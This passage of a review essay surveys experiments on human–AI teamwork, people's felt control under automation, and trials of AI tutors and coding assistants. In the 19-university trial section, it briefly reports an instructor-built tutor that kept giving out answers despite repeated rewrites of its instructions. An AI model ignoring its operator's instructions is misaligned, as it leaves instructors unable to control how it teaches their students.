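Seeing the partner's settings was enough to make it more predictable, but people enjoyed it more only when they could choose the settings. After allowing for score, people rated the fixed version 1.8 points more predictable than the hidden one on a 21-point scale, but no more enjoyable. They found the controllable version about as predictable as the fixed one, and more enjoyable and effective. They rated it about 1.4 points more enjoyable than the hidden version, a slightly larger difference than one extra delivered dish made.

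Having control over the agent also raised people's expectations of it. When they thought it hadn't followed its settings, they rated it lower, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves. Offering people settings that the agent then doesn't follow may make them like it less than offering no settings.

Before a final round in each kitchen, people chose which version to play with. The statistical model predicts that most would choose the controllable version if both scored equally. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people gave up points for predictability. But people had played only three rounds with the controllable version in each kitchen, so they may not have known which settings scored best.

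### Partners trained with many others

Other *Overcooked* experiments support Maes's side of the argument, because people often preferred the agent that was better at fitting in. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) wanted to train an agent that could play with anyone. An agent that trains only with copies of itself learns to play with partners that share its habits, so they first trained 32 agents separately, and these developed different habits. They saved each one as a beginner, half trained and fully trained, then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 versions. These practice partners never changed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

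In one-minute games with 114 people, this agent delivered more dishes than agents trained in three other ways, and people preferred it to all of them. When there were two cooking pots, it used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Several participants complained about partners that did not adjust. One wrote that some "did not adapt well to what I was doing," and another wrote that some got stuck "until I moved out of their way."

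The preferred agent also scored highest, so people may have preferred it because of its score. But score can't easily explain the preference in one comparison, where people significantly preferred an agent trained with an imitation of human players to one trained among a group of other agents, even though the two delivered similar numbers of dishes.

McDonald and Gonzalez got a similar result in a preliminary experiment with 59 people, who saw no settings. Training with varied settings had exposed the agent to many styles of play. In four of the five kitchens, it scored higher than an agent trained only with copies of itself, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, its training had given it little useful variety.

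In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to concentrate on the partners it found hardest to work with. 130 students each compared it with one of four rivals, and on average they preferred it in every comparison. The analysis excluded 18 questionnaires, some for being incomplete and others for negative scoring, such as zeros throughout. If some of those zeros were honest ratings, the reported averages are too favourable.

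The result was reversed in one kitchen, a ring that the cooks could go round in either direction. One rival agent always went anticlockwise, so people quickly learned to fit in with it. The new agent varied its route and ran into people more often. People rated the rival agent slightly higher and also scored slightly better with it. Li and colleagues attribute its good ratings partly to a misconception, because people gave it credit for being easy to adapt to. But an agent that is easy to adapt to does help the team, which is consistent with the higher scores.

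The direction round a ring is almost purely a convention, so the agent can lead by always going the same way. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study similarly said that a partner that chose one job and stuck to it left the other job free. Fixed habits were a problem when they blocked the person's way or when the person couldn't work out what they were.

All three groups also tested their own new method against their own versions of the alternatives. Strouse and colleagues' method won in their experiment but lost clearly when Li and colleagues rebuilt it as a rival to their own. These studies support the claim that people like partners who can cope with different styles of play, but they give less support to the claim that any particular training method produces the best partner.

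### What ratings can show

None of these agents built up knowledge of a particular person from one game to the next. Some reacted to the person's moves, and some had practised with many partners, but their training was over. The experiments therefore don't test the kind of agent Maes proposed, which gets to know its user over weeks or months. A short trial would put such an agent at a disadvantage, because it would make its early mistakes while people were forming their opinion of it.

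The same applies to an agent with strange but consistent habits. Siu and colleagues say that people would need extensive observation to understand Other-Play's private codes, and three games don't provide it. With practice, players might come to appreciate the agent or, as the experts' harsher ratings could suggest, dislike it more. But the experts and novices were different people, so comparing them can't show how one person's opinion would change. The brain-computer interface racers, whose engineers rarely recalibrated the decoder, had months to get used to it.

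The low stakes also limit how far these results apply. A player who chooses a pleasant but weaker partner loses a few points, or at most a few dollars. Surgeons, pilots and people whose pay depends on output might choose differently. The games also gave people a reason to want an active role, because playing is the point of a game, whereas few people would mind if a machine did most of a routine task such as filing.

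Ratings also don't separate the reasons people like something. In the target game, subjective ratings predicted which agent people would choose about 80% of the time, compared with 62% for scores and other recorded behaviour. But people filled in those ratings shortly before choosing, so the ratings and the choice may both reflect the same overall impression. McDonald and Gonzalez changed one thing at a time across their three versions, which makes their comparison more informative. Other experimenters have measured the feeling of control separately.

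In 1997, Shneiderman described satisfaction as a secondary measure, after learning time, speed, errors and how much people remember later. None of these studies brought people back on another day to test what they remembered, or tested how well they could do the job without the agent. The ratings show which partner people would choose for the next game, but people could choose the same partner whether it improved their own play or did the work for them.

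## Experiments on the feeling of control when a machine leads

Psychologists call the feeling of control the sense of agency, a person's feeling of having caused an action and its effects. Ana has it when she pushes a door open, but she may or may not have it when an automatic door opens just as she reaches for the handle. Experimenters need a way to find out whether she does.

### Asking people, and timing them

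The obvious way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people after a task to rate how much control they felt, or how much they caused the outcome. By then, their rating can reflect anything they have learned, including how well the task went.

The other way is to ask people to estimate a time interval, without mentioning control. A person presses a key, a tone sounds a moment later, and the person estimates the gap. People tend to judge it shorter when they chose to press than when the movement was involuntary. Psychologists call this intentional binding, because the action and its effect seem closer together in time. If the true gap is 500 milliseconds and someone says 450, the error is −50 milliseconds. Because people misjudge all sorts of intervals, researchers compare errors between conditions instead of relying on a single error.

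*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) treats binding as a sign of a feeling people have without reflecting on it, and the rating as a judgement they reach by reflecting. On this view, the two can differ without either being wrong.

### Four levels of autopilot

Later researchers often start from an experiment by Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched a simulated plane follow its route until another plane appeared in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to apply it. A message showed the result 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later. At each higher level of automation, the computer took over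 more of the steps.

| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

With each increase in automation, people judged the interval before the message to be longer and rated their own role in causing the manoeuvre as smaller.

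At the first three levels, people judged the same interval, from their own button press to the message, and nothing happened until they pressed. The interval seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer again when it had also set the heading. People therefore lost some of the feeling of control once the computer made the decision, even while they still carried out the action. Keeping a "confirm" button on an automated job gives the human a veto, and perhaps a legal signature, but doesn't preserve the feeling of having done the job.

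The lower ratings were also accurate. Someone who only presses a button contributes less than someone who works out the heading, so automation didn't distort people's view of their own role.

The timing results are harder to interpret. At full automation, people didn't press a button and instead judged the interval between a light and a sound, so that level is less comparable with the others. The level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. People with less to do may also pay more attention to time, which could lengthen their estimates regardless of how much control they feel. Berberian and colleagues report that the two measures were closely correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), but each correlation uses only four data points, and both measures changed in a consistent direction as automation increased, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

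A larger experiment found a similar decline with an even smaller intrusion by the machine. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, divided 180 people into three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, another pressed it after an alert from the computer, and for the third the computer produced the tone. The average errors in judging the delay were −29, +31 and +84 milliseconds. The alert accounted for about half of the total change, even though people still pressed the key themselves. Individual estimates varied by several hundred milliseconds, so we can infer little about any one person from these averages.

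Zanatto and colleagues also had people remember letters during the task. Remembering eight letters instead of two raised the error from 2 to 61 milliseconds in the group that received alerts, but made no significant difference in the other two groups. If the measure is sound, a machine's prompt reduces people's feeling of control more when they are already busy, which is when they are most likely to want prompts.

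The number of options seems to matter too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review of human–agent interaction, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. When a computer picks the heading, the person has only one option.

### Help that people experience as their own skill

Several experiments show that people can lose part of a task to a helping agent without feeling less in control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right keys. In one condition the computer carried out every command. In the other it ignored the wrong ones, so people reached the square more easily but the dot did not always respond to their keys. They reported more control in the second condition.

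People seem to infer control partly from success. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) tested this by having people steer a dot into a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the target counted as a success if it was white and a failure if it was blue, so people did almost the same thing in both cases. They still reported more control over the dot after a success.

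But better results don't always have this effect. Didion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a little computer assistance preserved people's sense of agency, while a lot of assistance reduced it even when it helped them reach their goals.

These findings may differ because of whose aim the machine served. The dot-steering computer removed mistakes on the way to a place the person was already trying to reach, which makes it a strong version of an agent that follows. The autopilot chose the heading, and people carried out its choice. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, applied this idea in a driving simulator. Another car cut in front of the driver and abruptly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the simulator began braking 0.1 seconds later, compared with the roughly 0.7 seconds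 a human driver needs.

The 19 drivers kept a steadier speed after the assisted braking and thought they had driven better. They rated their control nearly the same with and without help, above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, driving assistance lowered the sense of agency. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to shared intention, because this time the car did what the driver was about to do, only sooner.

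But the researchers didn't compare the assisted braking with braking that went against the driver's wishes, and they never told the drivers about the help, so some may not have noticed it. The drivers were also all young men, and 19 people are too few to rule out a small loss of control. The experiment supports the claim that people can keep the feeling of control when a machine does what they want, but it doesn't show how they would feel about the same braking if they knew a machine was helping.

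Concealed help also raises the awkward possibility that people might feel fully in control of a machine that leads them. If felt control depends on moving freely and doing well, this might be true of the machine in the cursor games that steered people to its own optimum without restricting their movements.

### What binding measures

So far, ratings and binding have mostly agreed. In two recent papers they differ, which casts doubt on the habit of treating binding as an indirect measure of what people really feel.

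In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, by Le, Burke and Bayliss, people tried to stop a growing circle before it turned red, and lost more points the later they stopped it. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling icon programmed to step in on 30% of trials if the circle grew large enough. Afterwards they rated their control from 1 to 100 and held down a key for as long as they thought the circle had taken to change colour.

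| | Experiment 1 (123 people) | Experiment 2 (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating, alone | 69 | 72 |
| Control rating, with Bobby | 63 | 62 |
| Reproduced interval as a share of the real one, alone | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Reproduced interval as a share of the real one, with Bobby | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People said they had less control with Bobby, but their shorter intervals would normally indicate a stronger sense of agency. These figures come only from trials in which the person stopped the circle, so people reported less control over actions that were entirely their own. When Bobby could only watch, people's control ratings were about the same as when they were alone.

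Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings by shared responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that someone else will call for help. They suggest that binding grew stronger because people had the extra option of leaving the job to Bobby and chose not to take it. The evidence is strong for the lower ratings but much weaker for the increase in binding, which only just meets the researchers' own statistical threshold for support after they combine both experiments.

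In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) went further by letting a computer move people's hands. Students gripped a motorised arm that controlled a cursor and used it to press one of two virtual buttons, which sounded a tone. They did this alone, with another student whose movements counted equally, or with a computer that chose a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it.

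The students rated their feeling of control on a scale from −3 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.6 when they acted alone, 0.2 with another person and −2.2 when the computer moved their hand, which means they felt almost no control with the computer. But their average estimates of the delay before the tone did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so binding did not reflect this loss of control.

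Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict an effect from what their bodies are doing, whether or not they intended it. Everyone could feel the button go down, even when the machine was pulling their hand. In the human pairs, the student who tended to lead showed stronger binding than the one who followed, and could presumably predict the shared movement better. Finding no difference between conditions doesn't prove that none exists, particularly as people's estimates drifted towards the middle of the range in both shared conditions. But the gap in reported control was very large, and a good measure of felt control should have detected it.

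*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an older experiment in which Obhi and Hall found binding when people shared a task with another human but not when they shared it with a computer, even on trials where people knew that they had produced the tone themselves. Across these experiments, a computer partner has eliminated binding, left it unchanged or strengthened it. The tasks differed greatly, which may explain the conflict. Until researchers know which features of a task matter, a designer can't use binding to choose between an agent that leads and one that follows. People's ratings have been more consistent. They report less control when a machine can act independently, and least when it acts for them.

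Berberian's main finding survives this doubt about binding, because the ratings fell at every level too.

### Giving instructions

People increasingly decide what to do and have a machine do it, which reverses the roles in the autopilot experiment. Didion and colleagues tested this arrangement with a simple game, with 47 people in the final analysis. A player pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" aloud, and a small ghost then moved in that direction and won or lost points. In another version, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

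Binding occurred between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, however specific the instruction was. But in their ratings, the players judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when they had only pressed the space bar, even if the ghost won them points.

The lack of binding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second interval began with the computer's voice and neither end of it was something the player did. Didion and colleagues didn't ask players to judge the whole interval from their own key press to the result. The ratings are easier to interpret. Like the autopilot results, they indicate that people need a meaningful choice to feel that they caused an outcome. Didion and colleagues therefore recommend that designers get people to reflect on what they have instructed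 a machine to do, rather than trusting them to feel responsible automatically.

### Handing over the decision willingly

People sometimes welcome a loss of control. *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay and colleagues, 2015) varied who assigned the tasks in a team of people and a robot. The person assigned everything in one condition, the robot assigned everything in another, and in a third the person picked their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. The robot allocated work better, and people preferred to give it the authority.

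This study and the autopilot study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. People can feel less responsible for a schedule and still be glad that someone else drew it up. The teams also worked more efficiently under the robot, so people may have wanted an efficient team more than they wanted to be led. And the robot decided who did what and when, but not what the job was for, so the preference might not extend to a robot that changed the goal.

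People can also hand over a decision and keep some say in when the machine acts. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a budget that shrank with each passing second and each move the computer made. A third had no help, a third could press a button to get it, and the rest set a timer beforehand, for example asking for five moves whenever they had been idle for ten seconds. The helper was an ordinary search program that always found the shortest solution, not a language model.

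People made similar progress and used similar amounts of help with the button and the timer, but they tended to prefer the timer. They rated the help's effectiveness 5.0 out of 7 with the timer and 4.1 with the button. The difference was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The type of control could itself have affected both, so the adjusted result calls for some caution. People with the timer decided in advance when the machine could step in, much as the *Overcooked* players chose their partner's settings before a round, and they reported no loss of control.

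Preferences for help varied with how people solved the puzzles. Among participants who had no help, most systematic planners said they would want it only when they asked for it, while those who worked by trial and error more often liked the idea of being offered help after failed attempts. A single rule about who should take the initiative is bound to annoy one group or the other.

### Chatbots and generative tools

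People in a conversation have to negotiate who leads as they go. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a 2026 study of people talking to a chatbot called Day, describes how they did this when they felt the chatbot was pushing the conversation along. Half of the 22 participants tested what Day could do. One told it an absurd story to throw it off, then watched to see whether it would bring the story up later. Another took back the lead outright, explaining, "I want to be the one that starts a topic."

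Tools that make images or stories often take the lead without anyone noticing, by filling in whatever the user left out. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) introduces a tool that shows its assumptions first. If someone asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party, the tool asks a few multiple-choice questions and draws an editable diagram that separates what the user specified from what the model inferred. Users can change any of it before the tool generates anything, or click "You Decide".

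Eight people from the researchers' institution tried the tool for half an hour. On a scale where 3 meant no change, they rated their sense of agency at 4.1 and their control at 3.9, but ownership at 3.2 and authorship at 2.8. All eight said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. But one felt no ownership of the result after choosing from options at every step, and was no longer sure "if this was what I wanted in the first place." The study had no control group, and the participants were rating a colleague's invention. Still, that participant identified a real problem with asking people to choose, because a machine that writes all the options can lead them even when they make each choice freely.

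Over longer periods, people may use "control" to mean something much broader. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The researchers used "agency" to mean people's ability to shape their own lives, which is different from the feeling of having caused a particular event.

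Most of these users thought chatbots had made them more capable. They described finishing work faster, understanding their own emotions, or knowing what to ask a child's doctors. Being more capable mattered more to them than the chatbot's reliability. One business owner relied on a chatbot for an investor presentation, and ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She wrote it herself but kept using the chatbot because she believed it had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil more of her potential.

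Someone can let an AI write every sentence of an email and feel more powerful, because the email gets the result they wanted. The dot-steering experiment showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. This makes the feeling of control a poor safeguard, since people who feel empowered have little reason to check what they have given up. Several users did worry about what they were giving up. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb.

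Beacock and colleagues chose people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had felt controlled by one and stopped is missing from the sample. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. They may have benefited most, or just had the most reason to hope they had. The researchers warn that an increase in perceived agency may not lead to lasting ability.

### Felt control, real control and taking over

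People can feel in control when they have none. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to brake a moving circle by pressing a key. The researchers warned them that the computer would often stop the circle regardless, and it did so in 86% of trials. In those trials people had no control over where the circle stopped, yet they rated their control at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 when their key press controlled the brake.

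In half of the automatic trials, the circle also flashed white when people pressed the key. The flash was unrelated to braking, but it raised the rating to 6.1. When the flash came at random moments instead, the rating fell. People seem to have treated a prompt response to their key press as a sign that the key worked.

Nakashima and Kumada wanted to raise the feeling of control because people who have only been watching automation are often slow to take over when it fails, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. If operators still feel in control, perhaps they will stay involved. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* similarly suggests that designers let operators keep working the controls even when the machine doesn't fully follow their inputs. Both ideas assume that the feeling keeps people alert. But an operator learns nothing from a flash about what the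 machine is doing, and someone who wrongly believes they control the brake might be less prepared for a failure than someone who knows they don't.

The opposite worry is that people who feel no control will stop paying attention. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argue that drivers who feel no control may disengage and rely too heavily on the car. This is plausible and would give designers a good reason to protect the feeling of control. However, Berberian and colleagues left even the simpler question, whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance, for future research.

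The best evidence on readiness to act comes from an experiment, described in Wen, Yun and colleagues' driving paper, that varied how well automatic emergency braking worked. One system missed half of the potential collisions, one detected them all, and one added false alarms. Drivers with the system that missed half stayed the most engaged and finished the course without a crash. With the other two, many drivers failed to react in time when a danger went undetected. Those drivers had learned from experience that the car would brake. The result suggests that readiness depends on what people expect to have to do. Wen and colleagues don't recommend making automatic braking worse, which would make driving more dangerous and more tiring.

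*Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) put 33 people in a simulator with a car that drives itself under some conditions and hands control back under others. It examined how these handovers affect drivers' sense of agency, trust and perceived danger. For safety, it matters more whether drivers who felt in control a minute earlier brake sooner when the car fails. Researchers could test this by asking drivers how much control they feel and then, without warning, making the car fail.

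## Trials of AI as a teacher

A driver who takes over when a self-driving car fails has to be able to drive as well as pay attention. An agent can teach people such skills, which leaves them to do most of the adapting. What they gain depends on the lesson. If Ben teaches Ana always to walk backward when they carry a table, that convention helps her only with partners who expect it, whereas learning to lift with bent knees helps her lift better with anyone.

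The robots in the earlier experiments mostly taught conventions. HERB's partners, for example, learned which way HERB turned the table. The robot that failed to lift the full bottle taught something between a convention and a fact about the world, because the bottle was heavy, but its weight mattered only to people working with that robot.

Leading someone to a new convention is worthwhile only if the partnership lasts long enough, but a general skill is still useful after the partnership ends. Researchers have to test people without the machine to find out whether they have gained such a skill.

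### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without laptops or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

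One group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give hints instead of answers.

Compared with the textbook group, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. GPT Base followed the pupils, as most asked it for the answer and it gave them one. GPT Tutor led because it kept to its own way of working, so pupils had to attempt the problem.

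The two programs also differed in accuracy. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions. Some of the harm may therefore have come from practising wrong methods. The trial took place in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the loss might be smaller today. But it might be larger if pupils have less reason to check the answers.

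GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and prevented the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had only the textbook. They thought they had done better, and GPT Base's users thought they had learned as much as anyone else. A school that judged either program by practice scores or pupils' opinions would have been wrong.

### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Professionals can also finish a task without learning much from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers write code with Trio, a software library that was new to them. Half the programmers could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

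The AI company Anthropic reported that the group with the assistant scored 50% in the trial and the group without it scored 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up part of the time it saved.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

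| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

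The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. This may be why they learned, since the trial's two main groups differed most on questions about finding errors.

But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and more able or curious ones may both ask better questions and do better in quizzes. The 86% also comes from just two people. The random assignment shows that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but not that the programmers who delegated would have scored 65% if someone had made them ask about concepts.

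### When an ordinary chatbot helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite average effect. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students in half the computer rooms were allowed to use AI. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, or 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068).

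The first result may be inflated, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

How the students used the chatbot and what they were learning may explain why a plain chatbot helped here and did harm in Turkey. The Middlebury students had a fixed amount of time, and with AI they spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. They most often asked the chatbot to explain something. They were also learning facts about a new subject, whereas the Turkish pupils had to practise a procedure, and pupils skip that practice when they copy the answer to an equation.

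The students who had the chatbot write for them got much better marks for their first essays, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's. The published percentages imply there were only about six of these students, so the result is a weak basis for advice.

Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using a tool are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes identified six, including the Turkish trial. In four, people steered away from simply taking answers scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no difference to scores. One of these compared a more structured tutor with ChatGPT, and the other gave students written advice, which led them to paste in fewer questions.

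### Who decides when help arrives

A learner who understands all this may still ask for too much help. Poulidis and colleagues ran a 12-week trial with chess club members. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that there were 216 participants, about half of them aged 18 or younger. The *Research platform overview* explains that everyone's training app gave the same automatic tips. One group could also ask for help that revealed the solution.

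The group that could also request help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the group that had only the automatic tips, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. INSEAD Knowledge reports that although participants in the first group knew the risk, their requests rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the last.

Here people learned less from the design that gave them more control. The puzzle-solvers in the previous section tended to prefer a timer set in advance over a help button. A similar arrangement might suit learners, who could set a limit before the game became difficult.

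People also tend to ask for feedback at the wrong moments. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert examined 52,000 players on a chess website. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well, but feedback on successes was associated with worse play later, and feedback on failures with better play. The feedback wasn't assigned at random, so players who study their failures may simply be more serious about improving.

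Withholding answers can go too far, however. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some got direct instructions about what to fix and others got questions meant to make them reflect. The direct instructions roughly tripled the odds that students revised their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. But students may have carried out the instructions without understanding them, so more revision doesn't necessarily mean they learned more.

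An AI can also leave the whole task to the person and comment on their work. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication this way and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. That is a very large effect, but its meaning depends on who defined empathy. If a trial scores people by the same criteria the coach uses, they could do well by learning the coach's conventions, which their friends may not share.

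### Tutors in larger trials

Two large studies from the second half of 2026 found that AI tutoring improved scores. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with two fairly simple prompts.

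People with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. People with human tutors gained about 0.6 points more than those with AI tutors, close enough to count as equivalent under the study's criteria. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. They also didn't compare the tutors with an hour of studying on one's own, and they gave the final test straight after the lesson.

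Northcutt and colleagues calculate that one AI tutor cost half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor paid $75 an hour. That works out to nearly 16 points gained per hour of human tutoring, but only about 7 of those were beyond what people gained without a tutor. Counting only those extra points, human tutoring cost about $11 per point. The AI tutor's cost per point would also rise, but would still be far lower.

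*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied whole courses, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools, then randomly chose which classes would use them at once and which would wait a term. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated business meetings, among other things.

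Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. This trial is the best evidence that AI can improve learning over a full term, but it can't show which tools worked or how much of the gain came from instructors rethinking their courses. A fairer test of the AI would also encourage instructors in the waiting group to redesign their courses, but without AI.

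In this trial, instructors did a good deal to adapt the agent to their own students before it taught anyone. One instructor repeatedly rewrote its instructions, but the agent "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions."

The tools had no detectable effect on course evaluations or recorded engagement. But when the researchers surveyed students in the AI classes, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and students who disliked the tools may have been less likely to do so. Still, the favourable replies were consistent with the rise in exam scores, which the course evaluations did not reflect.

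### Lessons for grandmasters

Experts have less to learn from a tutor that repeats textbook material, but chess and Go programs play better than any human, so they might teach even experts something new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to pass on some of what AlphaZero, a chess program, had learned by playing against itself.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

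In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the advanced pawn was now a weakness.

All four improved, by between one and five puzzles each. The published percentages work out at 13 correct out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it for the four together. But there was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice.

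An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero plays so well that learning its moves probably teaches good chess, but when several moves are equally strong, students may be learning only its habits. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned the program's move and then chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues also describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a similar puzzle afterwards. The study shows that top players can understand and sometimes reproduce the program's ideas, but not whether they then win more games.

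### What changed in Go

Records of professional games can help answer that question. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, and strong programs became available to players over the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

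Researchers scored each move using KataGo, a strong Go program. If KataGo's best move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

After the programs arrived, players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before then, the first move to depart from a known sequence was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

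To test whether players had just memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved. Moves later in the opening, when almost every position is new, also improved, as did replies to opponents who had departed from the program's line. Professionals therefore seem to have learned a skill they could use in unfamiliar positions, rather than just a memorised convention.

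The sudden change after decades of little progress makes the programs a likely cause. But all professionals lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group without AI. The researchers leave open whether the programs led players to try new moves and whether those moves then improved their play. KataGo also rates the moves, so players whose style came to resemble a program's might score slightly higher even when another move would work just as well against a person.

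### When a lesson is worth the time

If a lesson takes c extra minutes and saves s minutes each time the person later does the task, the person recovers the time after doing the task c/s times. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything. If understanding the library saved them half a minute on each later task, they would recover that time after five tasks. This calculation leaves out mistakes, which make understanding more valuable if the programmer has to check the AI's code.

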